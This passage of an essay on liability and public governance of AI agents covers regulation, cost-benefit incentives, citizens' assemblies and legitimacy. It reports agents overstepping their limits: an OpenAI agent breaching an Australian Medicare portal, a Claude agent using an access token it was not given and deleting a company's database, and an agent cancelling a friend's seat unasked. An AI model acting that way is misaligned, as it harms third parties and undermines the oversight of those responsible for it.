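There is a case for holding each of the principal, the deployer, the provider and the model developer liable. The principal chose to delegate and benefits from doing so. The deployer profits from using the agent on its customers and can monitor how it treats them. The provider decides when the agent must stop and ask, and sees failures across all its users. Only the model developer can change how the model reasons, though it usually knows the least about the particular job.

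Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply an old principle from the economics of law, which places liability on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. They point out that users may be unable to spot or fix a defect in an agent, which favours holding the provider liable. A single default set by the provider could have saved Karl's seat and all others lost the same way, whereas an extra sentence in Ruth's instructions could have saved only his.

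### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think nobody can fairly be held responsible for an act like this. Ruth did not foresee that her agent would drop a friend, and the engineers who built it had never heard of Karl. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that we may hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. The makers and users of a machine that learns often can't, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, so there is a "responsibility gap". In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war crimes by autonomous weapons.

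One reply is that people made many choices before the agent acted. The security company Orange Cyberdefense lists some of them: someone selected the model, defined the objective, supplied the tools and decided which safety controls to remove. The engineers could foresee that an agent with power over group bookings would sometimes cancel a seat, though they couldn't foresee Karl's case.

The other reply is that legal liability has never depended entirely on blame. Employers pay for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if they chose and supervised them carefully. In England, someone who keeps a dangerous wild animal pays for the injuries it causes, even if they weren't careless. Under a British law of 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim from the manufacturer. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *The rise of AI agents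 and the impact on human oversight*, takes self-driving cars as a model for AI agents, with more responsibility moving to those who design or deploy the agents as people supervise them less.

So lawmakers and courts decide whether a victim goes unpaid. Matthias is still right that under a rule requiring fault, many losses will stay with the victims because nobody was careless enough to be liable. Money also can't settle what the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap", in which people want to blame a wrongdoer and may find none who deserves it. Karl would probably be satisfied with £180, but the family of someone who died might still want someone to blame.

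### What the existing rules cover

The best-known ruling on the subject came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

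In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. *Who Owns the Agent?* draws the broad lesson that "if it acts on your website, it is your responsibility".

The ruling is narrower. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. Still, the reasoning fits any deployer whose system misleads its customers. It helps Karl much less, because the airline told him nothing false and it was Ruth's agent that dropped him.

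Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing, as Air Canada did, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. The law doesn't create a new claim, so people still can't recover losses that no other rule covers.

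The usual claim is negligence, which requires the victim to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. Gabison and Xian, who write about American law, explain that a principal can be negligent in selecting or supervising an agent. If an AI agent picks other agents for parts of a task, Gabison and Xian expect courts to treat a bad choice as a failure of supervision. A principal with enough control may also be liable for the agent's own wrongs, as employers are for those of their employees. It isn't clear how that rule would apply to software, since someone would have to decide whether a program can commit a wrong.

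Negligence law leaves two kinds of loss uncovered. The first is loss from accidents that happen even though everyone took reasonable care. The second is financial loss to strangers, because English and American courts are reluctant to award damages for it unless the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or also caused injury or property damage. Agents that book, buy and negotiate will mostly cause this second kind of loss. Karl's £180 loss is an example, as he has no relationship with Ruth's provider.

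The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some claims much easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer must pay for damage that a defect causes, even if it was not careless, and the victim need not have bought the product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in technically difficult cases they can presume a defect or a causal link. A model developer can also be liable as the maker of a defective component.

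But the directive provides compensation only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes purely financial loss, as well as property and data used only for work. Invasion of privacy or discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim. The directive also doesn't cover harm from an agent that its developer is still testing and has not yet put on the market or into service.

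| Loss | Attribution to the deployer | Negligence | New EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airline's chatbot misstates the refund rules | Covered | Covered, as in *Moffatt* | Not covered: financial loss |
| Ruth's agent gives up Karl's seat | Doubtful: it wasn't the airline's agent | Doubtful: financial loss | Not covered: financial loss |
| A personal agent deletes its user's family photographs | No deployer | Possible, if someone was careless | Covered, if the agent was defective |
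| PocketOS's agent deletes its database | PocketOS answers to its own customers | Possible, subject to the contracts | Not covered: business data |

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for some of these cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made negligence claims easier, partly by letting courts presume in some circumstances that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's behaviour. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have revived calls for such rules, including from Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Some of the debate concerns harm that systems cause during testing, which the new product rules don't cover.

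### A safeguard that costs £3

Liability also affects how careful companies are. Suppose a provider could add a check that stops its agents from removing people from group bookings. The check costs £3 per user each year and prevents a 1% chance of a £500 loss. On average it prevents £5 of losses, so it is worth having.

The provider will look only at the losses it has to pay for. If 40% of them reach it, through claims, refunds and lost customers, the check saves it £2 and costs £3, so it leaves the check out. Let s be the share of losses that reaches the provider, p the chance of a loss, L its size and c the cost of the safeguard. The provider adds the safeguard only if:

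s × p × L > c

Here s must exceed 60%. With a million users, the provider saves £1 million a year by omitting the check, and other people bear £3 million in unrecovered losses.

Contracts can't easily correct this. Gabison and Xian note that economists often favour letting the parties to a deal divide the risk, once the law has made clear who is initially liable. Ruth and the provider could agree that she pays a little more for a safer agent, but Karl isn't a party to that deal.

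**Strict liability** makes the provider pay without proof of fault. Whether this leads it to add the check depends on why it paid for so few losses before. Suppose 80% of losses lead to a claim, but only half of those claimants can prove that the provider was careless. Strict liability then raises the share of losses the provider pays for from 40% to 80%, the check saves it £4, and it adds the check. If instead only 40% of victims notice their loss, and all of them already win their claims, strict liability makes no difference.

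In principle, a negligence rule could work just as well. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described carelessness as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent on average. By that test, skipping a £3 check that prevents £5 of losses is careless. But only the provider has these figures, and under strict liability Karl doesn't have to find them. Strict liability also makes the provider pay for accidents that no sensible precaution would have prevented, which makes risky agents more expensive and may keep some useful ones off the market.

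**Higher penalties** make up for claims that nobody brings. If 40% of losses reach the provider, damages of two and a half times the loss, or £1,250, restore the full £5. The multiple becomes absurdly large when few victims recover anything. If only 1.6% do, as in the earlier example about appeals, it would have to be 62.5, and damages for a £500 loss would be £31,250. A single fine from a regulator can also make up for the missing claims. If the regulator has a one in four chance of catching the provider, the fine must exceed £4 million to outweigh the £1 million the provider saves.

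Insurance makes victims more likely to be compensated. A start-up with £1 million can't lose more than that, however much harm its agents do, so it may take bigger risks. If the law requires it to insure against the full harm, it pays for those risks through its premiums. But a flat premium removes the reward for being careful, and even a premium that falls when a provider adds checks on its agents reflects only the claims the insurer expects to pay.

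| Arrangement | What the £3 check saves the provider | Does it add the check? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of losses reach it | £2 | No |
| Strict liability raises the share to 80% | £4 | Yes |
| 40% reach it, with damages of 2.5 times the loss | £5 | Yes |
| 40% reach it, with insurance at a flat premium | £0 | No |
| 40% reach it, with a lower premium for adding the check | £2 | No |

AI agents are also difficult to insure because a faulty update could make a million copies fail at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen one at a time. Some insurers have become wary, and since January 2026 the standard policy wording that the data company Verisk writes for American insurers has included optional exclusions for generative AI.

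### What the UK regulators expect

British regulators have so far relied on existing law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) treats a business as responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

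The CMA also advises that a company using an agent to handle refunds should test it against customers' legal rights and the company's own terms, and have someone with appropriate experience regularly review its exchanges with customers. If the agent repeatedly fails to apply an extended returns policy, the company should correct the agent's instructions quickly. Courts may also find advice this specific useful when judging whether a company was careless.

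*When AI Acts*, from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, points out that a deployer remains liable to regulators even if it passes the risk to a supplier by contract. The contract may still let the deployer recover its money from the supplier.

The CMA has also taken a joint position with the other three digital regulators in the DRCF. According to a summary of their March paper on agentic AI, the DRCF warned that no UK regulator would accept "my agent did it" as a defence. An organisation remains responsible for obeying the law however autonomous its agent is. The regulators' joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal agents and describes each regulator's current work.

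The DRCF regulators followed with a letter on 16 November to the Chancellor, the secretaries of state responsible for digital policy and for business, and the minister for AI. In it, they list what they expect of firms and update ministers on their joint work. Neither the statement nor the letter changes the law, but they make it harder for a company to claim later that it thought an autonomous agent was a special case.

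The regulators are right that an agent's autonomy is no excuse, but they apply this principle mainly to businesses and their customers. When a shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, it is clear who is responsible. Ruth is a private individual whose agent harmed a friend, Karl, so most of the duties these regulators enforce don't bind her. Her provider is a business, but Karl isn't its customer.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gave more detail on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Its first concern is who needs a licence. An agent that only provides information may not require one, but that can change once it moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, highlights the FCA's warning that a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider.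 Some products will need authorisation from the start, and others will come to need it as their makers add features. The FCA says it will use its powers against firms that operate without permission.

*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists activities that may need authorisation, including payment services, credit broking and financial advice. Authorisation matters to customers partly because they can usually take complaints about an authorised firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. Authorisation also lets the regulator act before anyone has lost money.

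Authorised firms and their senior managers remain accountable even when an outside company supplies the AI. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would contain those risks in real time and under stress. The FCA's Consumer Duty also applies, so firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm and give customers the information they need. Putting a named manager's career at risk partly avoids the problem of many hands, because the manager can't shift the blame to the software or its supplier.

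Banks must also prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what its owner has consented to, what it may do, and where the customer can get help. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a digital wallet it controls, and what liabilities they would take on. The FCA leaves that decision to the firms. A cautious bank might refuse all such payments, which would protect it from claims but prevent its customers from using agents that work well.

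Separate guidance for consumers describes the choice between approving each transaction and letting an agent operate within set limits (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). It encourages people to find out beforehand what protection they would have if something went wrong. By 30 November the FCA had also outlined good and poor practice for firms and said that agents need clear limits (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers, but had not set a date for it when it published its expectations.

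### The United States and Singapore

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, takes a similar view of who is responsible. Brinsa reports that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. The FTC can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which cover many of the things an agent might do to a customer. But unlike the CMA, which can impose its 10% fines itself, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this general kind. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away its quickest way of getting refunds for consumers through the courts.

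According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Experts doubt that American law covers agents that go rogue, and members of Congress are drafting bills. Lawsuits are a reasonable way to deter large and obvious harms, but the £3 example suggests that they will do too little to deter small ones, because few people sue over a lost plane seat or an overpriced hotel. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's site, and providers may also try to use that ruling to argue that the user should pay when an agent does damage.

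In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI that gives companies more detailed advice on preventing accidents than the FTC does. It advises organisations to assess an agent's risks and limit its access before they use it, keep people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls, and give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly. It also recommends dividing duties clearly between model developers, providers, deployers and users, including through contracts. The framework carries no penalties, so a company that ignores it faces only whatever liability Singapore's ordinary law imposes.

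### Should model developers pay?

All three authorities look first to the company that uses the agent. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps in liability remain, "especially for AI model developers".

There is a good case for closing the gaps in developers' liability. A model developer tests its system before release and may know about faults that its customers can't discover. PocketOS could have stored its access token more safely, but it couldn't have retrained Claude not to use a token that nobody had given it for the job. One correction by the developer improves every product that uses the model. Developers can also limit by contract what a small provider may claim from them, so the provider may end up paying for a fault it could not fix.

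One argument against holding developers liable is that they know little about each use of their models. They don't choose the tools, permissions or instructions, and the same model may write poems in one product and move money in another. Gabison and Xian note that companies resist liability for risks they can't quantify because they can't anticipate what users will do. Companies might respond by charging more or by refusing to serve risky fields such as medicine, where a good agent could do a lot of good. Developers who give their models away have no revenue from them to cover claims and can't recall downloaded copies. And if developers paid for all the harm, deployers would have less reason to secure their access tokens.

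These objections count against making developers pay for every accident, but they are much weaker against holding developers liable for faults in the model itself. Some laws do reach developers. AB 316 applies to those who develop AI as well as those who use it, and the new EU rules cover makers of defective components. The gap in developers' liability is widest for purely financial loss, the kind of loss most agents can cause.

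The British rule for self-driving cars suggests a workable compromise. The victim would claim from the provider or deployer, whichever is easier to identify, and that company could recover the money from the model developer if it showed that the model was at fault. The company would need good records to show this, and the law would have to stop developers from excluding such claims in their contracts. Lawmakers would also have to let victims like Karl claim for financial loss. He could then claim his £180 from Ruth's provider without finding out who trained the model.

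## Public influence over the rules agents follow

Suppose Karl wins his claim and the provider pays him £260 for a new ticket. Its agents can still drop a passenger from a group booking without asking, so the same thing could happen to somebody else. Karl's claim contested only one action. To change the default rule that allowed it, he would have to prove something different, usually to a different person or body.

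A reviewer who hears Karl's appeal asks whether anyone had the right to give up his seat. Someone reviewing the default must ask how often agents drop passengers, how many of those passengers would have agreed, and how much trouble an extra checkpoint would cause everyone else. If 99 in 100 would have agreed, the provider might reasonably keep the default and compensate the one who wouldn't have. If half would have objected, the provider should change it. Karl knows only about his own case, and the provider holds the data on the other passengers.

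### Who writes the rules

AI companies write such rules for millions of tasks at once. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's public rules of conduct for its models, organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the rules and trains its models to respect the boundaries they set. Developers direct their own applications and users direct the model's work, both within those boundaries.

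Outsiders like Karl give no instructions in this scheme, but one of the five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. An agent that took this seriously might well have called Karl before cancelling his seat. A company's rules can therefore protect third parties, but third parties can't enforce those rules, and the company can rewrite them.

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, argue that AI agents increasingly work as both institutions and actors, since they shape the setting in which people act and also act in it themselves. Ruth's agent came with a rule about when to ask and also applied that rule, so no booking clerk was involved who might have found it odd and mentioned it to a manager.

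### Abiri's three principles

Abiri proposes three principles for making such rules legitimate in the eyes of the people who live under them.

The first, integration, is that important rules should come from sources a public already accepts as speaking for it. These include legislatures, regulators, professional bodies with public duties, and industry codes that a regulator supervises. One version, "public constitutional AI", would bind a model to rules that a political community adopts and amends through public procedures. Abiri also wants scheduled revisions and a way to petition for changes, with the rule-maker required to respond.

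American law already imposes a duty like this on federal agencies. In 1999 campaigners petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that the agency's reasons had no basis in the statute, so it had to reconsider. A customer who fills in a provider's feedback form has no comparable right to an answer.

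Familiarity, the second principle, requires rules and reasons in forms that people know how to use. Abiri takes from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, the idea that each country has its own trusted ways of testing public claims, such as hearings or expert reports. An AI provider should publish a rulebook in plain language, keep a log of changes, and warn people before important ones. Karl could then look up what the agent may do to other people's bookings and when the provider introduced that rule. Abiri warns that disclosure can reduce trust if it reveals a fault without any way to correct it.

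The last principle is contestation, a credible, impartial review of a decision. A company could run its own appeals unit, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. The provider should not choose which cases the outside body hears, and the body must be able to see the record. Abiri also wants a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed. With such a register, Karl's £260 case might help the next passenger, because anyone could see that the provider had paid out and kept its default.

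Abiri would reserve public rule-making for systems that materially affect speech, access and opportunity, or people's legal position. For other systems, publishing and registering the rules may be enough. A default about group bookings probably belongs in this second group, but one about benefit claims does not.

### Can a company authorise itself?

Abiri also argues that being fair doesn't give a company public authorisation. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that corporations can copy the procedures of courts, but their authority still doesn't come from the consent of the people they govern.

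Some of Abiri's evidence complicates this. In a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), respondents in China saw policies as more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even without independent courts or guarantees of rights. This was also true of online censorship, though fair and respectful treatment had a larger effect. If legal form alone can win some acceptance for censorship, a company that publishes clear rules and follows them can presumably win some too. Abiri accepts this but expects such acceptance to be fragile in democracies, where people want a say. That seems likely, but the Chinese study doesn't test it.

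A company may also adopt such forms mainly for show. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that organisations can win deference by displaying policies and review boards that change little in practice.

A better objection is that people live happily under many private rules. Footballers accept the authority of the offside rule, for example, though nobody votes on it. But that rule binds only people who have chosen to play. Similarly, a provider needs no public mandate to decide how chatty its agent is, because that affects only its customers. Abiri's argument is much stronger for the default that made Karl lose his seat, because it binds people who never agreed to it.

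A government that wrote every rule for AI models could order them not to criticise it, and a legislature would be slow to correct a silly default. The law could instead set a few limits, such as a ban on removing someone from a booking without their agreement, and let companies decide the rest. That ban would give Karl a protection backed by public authority.

### When users really choose

Providers can reply that users authorise the rules by choosing the product. The economist Albert Hirschman called the pressure customers exert by leaving "exit", and the pressure they exert by staying and complaining "voice". Exit works well if a rival offers a different rule, users can discover the difference before they commit, and switching is easy. It would probably push a provider to fix an agent that asked far too many questions, because users would notice within a day.

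Switching agents works badly when users can't see what they are losing, as in Anthropic's market experiment. It also becomes harder as an agent learns its user's habits and collects permissions for many accounts.

Karl can't switch providers, because the agent that harmed him was Ruth's. Competition may even make rules worse for people like him. Suppose that dropping companions without asking saves the average user £8 a year and costs other travellers £20. A provider that adds a checkpoint protects those travellers but gives its own customers a worse deal, and may lose them to a less scrupulous rival. Ruth might leave her provider after a row with Karl, but a user who never hears about a companion's loss has no such reason to leave. Switching providers is therefore a reasonable remedy for the visible faults Ruth complains about, but not for harms like Karl's.

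### Regulators, consumer groups and courts

People who can't leave need some form of voice. Seven avenues are open to them, at least on paper:

| Avenue | Who can start it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A regulator or ministry, after which anyone can respond | Binding rules or official guidance |
| Consumer body's complaint | A recognised consumer group | What a regulator investigates, and later its rules |
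| Representative lawsuit | A person or group suing for many others | The defendant's practice, and sometimes the law |
| Ombudsman | Usually a person affected, after complaining to the organisation | One outcome, with recommendations about the practice |
| Incident report | Usually the company involved | What the authorities know, and what they do next |
| Independent evaluation | Researchers, though deeper tests need the company's consent or a legal power | The model, if the company responds to the findings |
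| Citizens' assembly | A government, company or charity that pays for it | Whatever somebody with power agrees to adopt |

**Consultation** can produce a firm rule quickly. In 2025 Britain's driving test agency consulted on how to stop bots and resellers from grabbing test slots, and the government then announced that only learners themselves would be able to book their tests. But officials can't be sure who is responding. When the US communications regulator consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received over 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Personal agents will make it easier to submit both genuine and fake responses. Regulators also need to know about new developments before they can consult on them. Loosemore quotes the UK regulators' November letter on personal agents, in which they complain that firms' engagement "has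 not been consistently early or open".

**Consumer bodies** can complain about losses that individuals overlook. In the UK, certain groups can send the competition authority a "super-complaint" about a whole market, and the authority must publish a response within 90 days. Citizens Advice, a charity, used this power in 2018 to object that companies charged loyal customers more than new ones. The financial regulator, which was also studying insurance prices, later banned home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. As with Ruth's overpriced hotel, each customer paid a little too much and few had any reason to check. A group with data on thousands of bookings could make a similar complaint about agents that favour sponsors.

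**Representative lawsuits** can change a default across a whole industry. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Planet49, a lottery website that used a pre-ticked box to obtain consent for cookies. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, and the ruling applied to every website in the EU. Claims for money are harder. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court stopped a case against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users because the claimant hadn't shown what each of them had suffered. Passengers who lost seats could use the ticket price as evidence of their loss.

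**Ombudsmen** are free to use, and some can make binding awards, but many can only recommend remedies. In 2024 the UK's parliamentary ombudsman found that the government had been too slow to tell women that their state pension age was rising, and recommended compensation. The government apologised but refused to pay. A provider could also reject the rulings of an ombudsman for AI agents unless the law made them binding.

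**Independent evaluators** can test a system without waiting for someone to be harmed. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, the three companies had cut those errors by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. This is good evidence that public testing can change a product, and that companies may not act on a problem until somebody names them.

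Researchers could test the booking default in the same way, by creating group bookings and counting the lost seats, but they could not easily learn why the provider chose it. Automated monitors could help with the volume, but Almeida and colleagues argue that people should lead audits, because adding software to watch software leaves people less and less room to decide.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not learn about it until September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

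Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister tabled in parliament after a senator asked for them. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

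| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a security flaw | 88 |
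| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 of the 92 days to identify the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past runs. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in the government, and did so by writing to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The government took another nine days to pass the news upwards. A law requiring companies to report within, say, three days of discovering an incident could have removed most of the 29 days. It would not have made OpenAI find the breach sooner, and a report also needs to reach somebody who will recognise its importance.

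In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. It promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force. The Australian government ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

It also commissioned a review from its own agencies. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines.

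On 10 November the government announced a new AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to keep disclosing their safety frameworks. None of this is law yet, and the government plans to legislate in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models.

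Public notice worked badly in this case. Fire-alarm oversight depends on somebody noticing the harm, and for almost three months nobody outside OpenAI could have complained. Once the government knew, this one incident did more to change the rules than a thousand appeals might have. But the victim was an embarrassed government with the power to write new laws. Karl has no such power, and a cancelled plane seat doesn't look like a safety incident. A reporting duty would help people like him only if it also covered patterns of small losses, such as one company's agents dropping 1,000 passengers without asking.

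A law that requires companies to report incidents to a regulator should probably also set a deadline for publishing the reports, with exceptions for flaws that nobody has yet fixed. The government and OpenAI both had reasons to manage when the public learned of the breach. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

### Citizens' assemblies

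All these avenues let people respond to rules that somebody else has written. A citizens' assembly lets members of the public, usually chosen at random, study a question and propose the rules themselves.

Companies have tried giving the public a say in these rules. Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, brought together 1,000 people to draft principles for AI. Anthropic trained an experimental model on these principles, and in 2024 it added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The exercise did change the rules, but Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

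In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports a sample of 503 people from India and the United States, and lists Microsoft, PayPal and DoorDash among the other participating companies. It gives two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Karl would want a third, about what agents may do to people who don't use them. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, which announced that CIP was joining the forum, comes closer to his question by asking what limits agents should have when they act for users. It also observes that companies are already deploying agents, and so deciding these questions by default.

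Assemblies can instead examine a law, judging rules that a legislature can pass. A month before that forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, according to its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The lab compared their views with those of control groups, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

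Governments can also consult the public about their own use of AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. This process fits Abiri's principle of integration well, because residents already accept the county as an authority and can vote its leaders out.

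When citizens' assemblies fail, the problem usually comes after the assembly ends. *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (Leighninger, 2026) finds that even very well-run exercises often end in sensible proposals that "quietly go nowhere", while less ambitious ones sometimes influence what governments do. An assembly in Taiwan succeeded with the help of a willing government. In early 2024, when Audrey Tang was digital minister, the government asked about 450 citizens what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, and that summer the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. Frazier (2026) interviewed Tang about such assemblies in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*.

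In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would stop a company from choosing only the questions and answers it liked. But without a government to enforce its decisions, the assembly would have to rely on its moral authority. For the rules on agents, a national assembly whose proposals a regulator must adopt or publicly reject looks more promising.

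Assemblies are also expensive and involve few people. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. The 746 participants preferred being represented by agents to giving their views to a single AI model, but most preferred to take part themselves. On scales where the single model scores 0 and taking part directly scores 100, the agents scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness.

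The agents shifted policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, but an agent had more influence if its instructions made it more verbose or less cooperative. That would be a serious flaw in a vote on public rules, because people who know how to write such instructions would have more influence. Prabhu recommends using such agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them. The agents could be useful for the hundreds of minor rules that no assembly will have time to discuss.

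### When the agent deals with the state

The case for public rules is strongest when citizens use agents to deal with public services. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to claim a disability benefit for her mother. If the agent understates how much help her mother needs, her mother may lose income she has a right to. If it overstates the need, her mother may have to repay the money or face an accusation of fraud. If the department refuses to deal with AI agents, they can't claim the benefit elsewhere.

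Loosemore argues that the rules for agents in public services shouldn't become a subset of the rules for shopping. In mid-November he knew of no senior figure in the UK government who had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. He warns that waiting will let the big technology companies shape the practice in their own interests.

Businesses and public services should treat agents' speed differently. A hotel may sell its last room to whoever asks first. If a hospital gives out appointments that way, patients with fast agents will get them ahead of patients who are sicker or who have to telephone. Timcke (2025) lists equality before the law among the conditions for legitimate power. A hospital could respect that principle by allocating appointments by need, or by holding some back for people without agents.

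Banning agents is simpler, but it can shut out people who need help. Britain's rule on booking driving tests stops resellers but also stops an honest instructor from booking for a nervous pupil. The British benefits system, by contrast, lets an approved relative or friend act for claimants who can't manage their own affairs. A similar approval could record that Ruth's mother, or someone entitled to act for her, has authorised the agent for a specific claim.

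The state would still need a way to reach the person. Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud after sending its questions to online accounts they no longer checked. An agent that filed an official letter under "read later" could cause the same harm, so a department should send any decision about a person's rights to that person as well as to the agent. Some services already keep staff available alongside their own AI. Healthdirect Australia's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust* (2026) describes a public assistant with a nurse "always one step away". A benefits office could have a member of staff ring Ruth's mother when an agent's answers don't make sense.

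Public services, unlike Karl, can also set conditions for providers before they let an agent in. A department could require every agent to show its user the completed form before submitting it, and to keep a record that the user can produce in an appeal. A ministry that set such conditions by regulation, after consulting claimants, would meet much of Abiri's test. The provider would still write the rest of the agent's rules, but it could not decide alone how carefully the agent applies for a claimant's income.

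## Whether limits and challenge are enough

Suppose Ruth's next agent has a firm spending limit, keeps a readable record and stops for approval before it changes anyone else's seat. Karl can appeal for free to an independent reviewer, and a regulator can order the provider to change its defaults. Even then, it is an open question whether the agent's power over Ruth and Karl would be legitimate.

Limits and challenge are necessary for legitimacy if no agent's power can be legitimate without them, and sufficient if power that has them needs nothing more to be legitimate. One claim can be true without the other. A ticket, for example, is necessary for boarding a plane but not sufficient, because the airline may cancel the flight.

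### Pettit's case for sufficiency

The best argument that limits and challenge are enough comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who works in the republican tradition of political thought (unrelated to the American party). Republicans define freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master. Pettit's *Republicanism* (2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes domination as depending on someone's decision with "no come-back" against it.

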